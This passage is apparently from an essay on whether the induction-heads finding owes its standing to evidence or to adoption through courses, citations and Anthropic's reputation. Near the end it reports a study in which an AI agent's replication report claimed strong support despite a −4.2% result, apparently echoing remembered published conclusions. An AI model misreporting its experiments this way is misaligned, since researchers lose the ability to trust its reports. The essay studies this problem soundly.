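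Greenberg simulated what would have happened if supportive papers had also cited the unfavourable results available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities in the citation network, as measured by the kind of calculation search engines use to rank web pages. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern in research on removing cancer that has spread to the lungs, where an article questioning the operation received only two citations in the network studied.

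These terms fit some of the statements about induction heads. Pouw and colleagues present an argument as a finding, which resembles a mild case of transmutation. Applying a result about loss to few-shot learning is closer to diversion. A tutorial or textbook that repeats the broad claim without new data can amplify it if later writers cite that text as support.

### Where the comparison fails

Seven hand-picked texts are not enough to measure citation bias. Greenberg could measure it because he had collected every relevant paper he could find and knew which results each one cited. A similar study of induction heads would need to do the same, and also separate citations of the narrow claim from citations of the broad one.

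The timing also differs from the muscle-disease case, where authors ignored unfavourable data that had been in print for years. The most direct evidence against the broad claim about few-shot accuracy appeared only in 2025. Someone who repeated the claim without its caveats in 2023 was careless, but was not ignoring those experiments. Repeating it that way in 2026 is harder to excuse.

The laboratory behind the supportive muscle papers never cited one of its own unfavourable studies, though it cited other experimental papers about beta amyloid 104 times. By contrast, Olsson and colleagues rated the weakness of their own evidence and listed results they couldn't explain. Later researchers have kept testing the induction-heads idea, so its support has not grown through citation alone.

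Greenberg studied why people believed the claim and did not test whether it was true. Similarly, an exaggerated citation can't show that induction heads are unimportant, and it doesn't necessarily undermine the paper that contains it. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, a systematic review, points out that a misquotation matters more when the argument depends on it. Pouw and colleagues' measurements would be the same if they had described the 2022 paper perfectly. Exaggeration matters more in a tutorial, because readers come for the explanation and many may never read the original paper.

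## How much of the finding's status comes from adoption rather than evidence?

An exaggerated summary can make a finding seem stronger than it is, but it doesn't explain why so many people have heard of induction heads. The evidence may have been good enough to earn them a place in introductions to the field, or Anthropic's name, Nanda's videos and ARENA's exercises may have made them familiar to newcomers regardless of the evidence. Both explanations are partly true, but the balance differs between the narrow claim and the broad one.

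### The case for evidence

Repeating the main test of the narrow claim takes minutes. Researchers have found induction heads almost wherever they have looked, including in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, EleutherAI, Meta and Alibaba. The abstract of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* refers to "robust evidence" for the heads, but describes them only as a component that "may be critical" for in-context learning. If the finding's status depended on evidence alone, most papers would describe it roughly this way.

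The finding has also led to new experiments, some of which support a link between the heads and in-context learning. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training texts that cause induction heads to form. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects some property of the trained model. They removed a small share of the most influential texts from the training of Pythia models, or added more of them. Both changes affected how the heads emerged, while removing or adding random texts had no effect. Repetitive, highly structured text such as LaTeX and XML code contributed most to the heads' formation.

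In-context learning changed along with the heads, which Chen and colleagues call direct causal evidence for the link. This is better evidence than two events coinciding in training. But the broad claim goes further than a link, because it requires the heads to account for most in-context learning. Models probably also learn other ways to use context from repetitive text, so removing that text could affect in-context learning in more than one way. In the Hapax experiment, which also changed what models learned from repetition, few-shot learning survived on tasks that needed a new answer.

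### The case for adoption

The broad claim became well known before anyone had tested it thoroughly in large models. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of how familiar induction heads were. It reports a survey of 138 people in NLP, conducted between March and June 2024. One question was about how often respondents used concepts from interpretability research in their daily work. It gave induction heads as an example, alongside probing and the residual stream, without explaining them.

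Survey respondents who worked on interpretability typically used concepts such as induction heads often, and the others typically used them sometimes. The survey asked about all the concepts together, so the answers don't show how many people used induction heads. But its designers evidently expected NLP researchers to recognize the term, including the 61% of respondents who worked on other subjects.

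A concept can also spread because it helps people talk about models. Mosbach and colleagues found that many influential interpretability papers introduced new metaphors, such as the residual stream. "Induction head" is useful in the same way, because it is a short name for something that otherwise takes a sentence to describe. People can adopt the name without accepting, or even knowing, the broad claim.

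Being published by Anthropic probably raised the finding's status too. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the whole mechanistic interpretability community. Their example is sparse autoencoders, which many groups took up after promising results from Anthropic in 2023, although NLP researchers had worked on sparse encodings for years. They also point to millions of dollars in grants from charities concerned about AI risk, and to student societies that discuss the subject over free meals. None of these influences depends on how much in-context learning induction heads explain.

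Nanda made the walkthrough of the 2022 paper for people who hadn't read it, though he expected those who already understood transformers to get more from it. This is a sensible way to teach a long paper, but viewers who never read it rely on the presenters for its caveats, and the video stops partway through the paper.

### Did the courses come before the tests?

If adoption ran ahead of the evidence, courses should have started teaching the finding before independent researchers tested it. The dates fit that order for only one of the two claims.

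| Date | Event | What it contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | Olsson and colleagues publish the paper, with two outside replications | Independent support for the narrow claim |
| Early 2023 | Nanda's guide sends newcomers to the induction-heads tutorial | Adoption |
| May–June 2023 | ARENA includes induction heads in its compulsory days | Adoption |
| 2024 | Crosbie and Shutova remove induction heads from models with 8 and 20 billion parameters | Support for a large role in few-shot accuracy |
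| February 2025 | Yin and Steinhardt remove induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads | Evidence against the broad claim for few-shot accuracy |
| Later in 2025 | Şahin and colleagues train a model with little incentive to copy | Further evidence against it, for tasks that need a new answer |

Outsiders had confirmed the narrow claim in other organizations' models by the time the paper came out, more than a year before ARENA made the topic compulsory. But researchers did not directly test the broad claim in large models until after the course exercise had become standard.

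This matters only if courses taught the broad claim along with the exercise. ARENA's exercise doesn't depend on that claim, because a student can find the heads in a two-layer model without believing anything about large ones. But a chapter on Bau Lab's teaching website opens with the question of how large models solve new tasks from examples in the prompt, then introduces induction heads. A student would naturally conclude that the heads are the answer, although the 2022 study measured something else.

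### Did anything change after 2025?

A field that follows the evidence should have changed how it describes induction heads after the 2025 results. Those results didn't contradict the narrow claim, so ARENA had no reason to change its exercise, and keeping it in 2026 doesn't suggest that ARENA ignored the results. A better sign would be whether courses now teach function vectors beside induction heads. BlueDot makes function vectors optional, while Northeastern University's 2026 course assigns a paper on them and has no session on induction heads. But Northeastern's schedule doesn't include reasons for these choices, so the 2025 results may not have influenced them.

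Papers that make claims about in-context learning had more reason to change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, describes a widespread view that induction is "a fundamental building block of in-context learning" and of the reasoning abilities that emerge in these models. This is probably an accurate report of what people believe, but readers are likely to take it as a report of what experiments have shown, and the passage doesn't mention that anyone has challenged the idea.

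Later in the review, Sawant and Krejčí describe the heads as "key to the ability to learn in context". They then explain the clamping experiments from *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, whose abstract says only that the heads may be critical. They omit this uncertainty, although the experiments used a small artificial task and couldn't settle the question for large language models.

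A widely repeated claim can pass unchanged through a scoping review, the method they chose, because such a review maps the research on a subject and doesn't have to judge the quality of each study. They gave priority to work from 2025 and 2026, but that doesn't help much if nobody weighs the recent papers against the older ones.

The survey by Barez and colleagues, also from 2026, is much more careful about which models the causal evidence covers. Its notebooks let readers reproduce key findings from the methods it discusses. Two reviews are too few to show a trend, but they show that the unqualified version was still in circulation more than a year after the direct evidence against it appeared.

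### Findings that spread in other ways

Comparing induction heads with similar findings can help show how much their publication and teaching mattered. Ideally, the findings would be equally well supported and differ only in how they reached people. The three below don't meet that standard, but each is informative.

| Finding | Early publication | What it described | Place in teaching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
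| Attention heads in BERT | Peer-reviewed NLP workshop, 2019 | Single heads that track features of language | Often missing from guides that begin in 2021 or 2022 |
| Induction heads | Anthropic's website, 2021 and 2022 | A pair of heads that continues repeated text | An early exercise at ARENA |
| The name-picking circuit | Machine learning conference, 2023 | 28 heads in one small model | After induction heads at ARENA; week 8 at Northeastern |
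| Function vectors | Machine learning conference, 2024 | Heads that carry a representation of the task | Optional at BlueDot; week 5 at Northeastern |

In *What Does BERT Look at?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues analyzed attention in BERT, a language model Google had released the year before. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, work from 2019 connected attention heads to grammar both through correlations and by intervening in models, but other NLP researchers soon questioned how much attention patterns could explain. The induction-heads finding had an advantage over this work because it described how two heads work together. That would be a good reason for a guide to prefer induction heads as an example of a circuit, but not to leave out the earlier work entirely.

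Comparing induction heads with the name-picking circuit roughly separates the effect of teaching from that of simplicity. The name-picking circuit had many of the same advantages. Researchers at Redwood studied it with the forerunner of TransformerLens, and ARENA built exercises on it. Nanda recorded *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* with three of the researchers, and in it described the circuit as perhaps the third to be well understood in a real model. Even so, ARENA puts it after induction heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* sorts the circuit's 28 heads into seven classes, whereas a beginner only has to follow two heads to understand the basic induction circuit. That difference in complexity is enough to explain the order, so access to the same teachers and software doesn't automatically make a finding the first exercise.

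Function vectors came out of academic research and went through conference review. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) reported that the vectors were robust to changes in context and could trigger a task even in ordinary text with no examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) later found an important limit. When they extracted vectors for the same concept from open-ended questions and from multiple-choice questions, the two vectors were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

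So a peer-reviewed finding also needed correcting, about two years after its conference publication. The strongest evidence against the broad claim for induction heads appeared after about three years. Two cases can't show which way of publishing leads to faster corrections, but they give no reason to assume that conference review would have prevented the problem.

Teachers also affect what a course covers. David Bau co-authored the function-vectors paper, and his lab's teaching website includes the chapter on induction heads. His lab has therefore taught the rival finding as well as its own, which is evidence that teachers don't simply promote their own results.

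### What citation counts can tell us

The academic search engine Scinapse lists 1,113 citations of the BERT paper by Clark and colleagues, but gives no date for the count. We can't use this figure to rank the BERT paper against the longer induction-heads paper. A fair comparison would need a count for each finding from the same service on the same date, and would have to allow for the BERT paper's head start of nearly three years and for citations split between Anthropic's website and arXiv. But the figure does show that many researchers knew of the BERT paper, so lack of notice can't explain why guides that begin in 2021 leave out such work.

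Even perfect counts would be hard to interpret, because the field has grown so quickly. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted papers in a different set of venues and reported 100 on the subject in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth.

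Suppose one in three papers on mechanistic interpretability cites the 2022 study. If the field grows from 27 papers a year to 100, the study's annual citations from these papers rise from 9 to about 33. A graph of its citations would look as if support for the study were growing rapidly, even though its reputation among researchers hadn't changed.

Mosbach and colleagues analyzed a network of more than 185,000 papers and found that other papers cited influential interpretability work mostly as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results. Most of these citations are therefore little evidence of whether the cited finding held up when tested. The network started from papers at two NLP conferences, and Mosbach and colleagues warn that it may miss influential work on forums and company blogs, where much of the early discussion of induction heads took place.

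### Good results are easier to teach

These comparisons are difficult mainly because clear, robust results are more likely to end up in courses. A teacher needs an exercise that works every time, and induction heads provide one. Their popularity may therefore be partly due to good evidence, in which case it makes no sense to treat adoption and evidence as competing explanations.

One way to separate the effects of adoption and evidence is to compare the narrow and broad claims. Both come from the same paper and have benefited from the same publicity, and they differ mainly in the evidence for them. If evidence alone determined their status, writers would state the narrow claim with confidence and treat the broad claim as an open hypothesis. Some do, but others present both as established.

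The quality of the evidence can explain why people teach induction heads, but not why a textbook or review leaves out the qualifications on what the heads explain. That omission is the best reason to think adoption has added something to the broad claim's reputation. The broad claim probably gains credibility from the narrow one. A student who has seen an induction head at work has good reason to trust the paper that described it, and may extend that trust to the paper's less certain conclusions.

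The comparison isn't perfect, because the broad claim is also more interesting. A single explanation for in-context learning would be important if true, so writers might repeat the claim just as often if no course had ever taught induction heads. Adoption has probably helped the broad claim, but there is no reliable way to estimate by what percentage.

Popularity has also improved the evidence, because a well-known claim attracts researchers who want to test it, and free software made this one easy to test. Yin and Steinhardt found the attention heads they studied with TransformerLens, the same library that students use. If the finding had remained obscure, fewer people would believe the broad claim now, but probably fewer would have tried to disprove it.

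### Is every completed exercise a replication?

Students who do the course exercise replicate only part of the narrow claim. This weakens the argument someone could make to defend the finding's status, that hundreds of students have replicated it and most machine learning results have been replicated less often.

The number of students who reproduce the finding adds less evidence than it seems to. If a thousand people run the same code on the same trained model, their results still cover only one model. The first few runs might catch a mistake in the original analysis, but later ones mainly test whether the student can write the code. Running the test on a new model adds more evidence, because the heads might not be there.

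Students also know in advance that a stripe should appear, so when it doesn't, they look for a bug. Their failed attempts therefore never count against the finding, whereas a failure in a real replication would count as a result.

AI systems that replicate research can have a similar problem. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator that runs a project's code as well as reading its report. They tried it on 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research. Ten were an AI agent's attempts to replicate known results, ten were the agent's investigations of open questions, and ten were repositories written by human researchers.

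More than 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results. These figures overstate the problems, partly because MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times and counted a check as failed if any of the three assessments failed it. "Reproducibility" also covered whether the code contained unnecessary repetition, on which the evaluator and human experts agreed only 30–40% of the time. The agent made some of the other errors early in its notebooks and fixed them a few steps later. The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of individual checks on average.

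Some failures were much more serious. In one, the agent was asked to replicate the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit it identified scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name, but the agent's report concluded that the results strongly supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents may do this because they remember the published work from their training data. If so, famous findings are harder for AI agents to replicate honestly, because an agent can report the known conclusion whatever its own experiment shows.

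Induction heads were another of the ten replication tasks, and Bai and colleagues call them "a foundational benchmark". They don't report a separate overall result for that task, but all ten replications, including this one, failed the check for statistical significance. The induction-heads replication must have passed the checks on whether the finding generalizes, because every failure on those checks came from a human-written repository. However, passing the check on new models required only one successful example.

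The paper also describes induction heads wrongly in one place. Its list of tasks describes the one on induction heads as explaining why a model gives recently seen tokens a lower probability, which is nearly the opposite of what they do. The appendix correctly explains that an induction head predicts "B" after "A B … A", so the error may be only in the list, but it shows that people can call a finding foundational and still describe it wrongly.

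### How Feynman diagrams spread

Feynman diagrams are a well-documented example of an idea that spread through training. Richard Feynman introduced them in 1948 to organize calculations about how light and charged particles interact, but at first few physicists understood how to use them. In *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), the historian David Kaiser found that most learned from somebody who already did, often face to face, and that published instructions alone were rarely enough. Freeman Dyson was especially important because he wrote out the rules for using the diagrams and coached young physicists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who then took the technique to their next jobs.

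Nanda's role has been a little like Dyson's. He left the group where the method started, turned its working habits into tools and instructions that others could follow, and trained people who went on to train more. But someone with an internet connection can now learn to find an induction head without meeting anyone who has done it, because a notebook that runs and shows the expected stripe can replace much of the personal coaching that Kaiser describes.

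Kaiser's history also describes a method that spread beyond its original justification. The diagrams worked well for light and electrons because more complicated diagrams contributed less and less to the answer. That wasn't true of the strong forces inside the atomic nucleus, but physicists used the diagrams there too. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any calculation in that area that relied on them. Olsson and colleagues' caveats about large models had a similar purpose, and some later writers have given them just as little attention.

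However, the comparison with Feynman diagrams fits the induction score but not the broad claim. The diagrams are a tool for calculation, and physicists could find them useful for new problems even where the original theory broke down. Researchers can likewise use the induction score to choose which heads to study, whether or not the broad claim is true. The broad claim is about how language models work. Widespread use of the score shows that the score is convenient, but it can't show how much in-context learning the heads provide.
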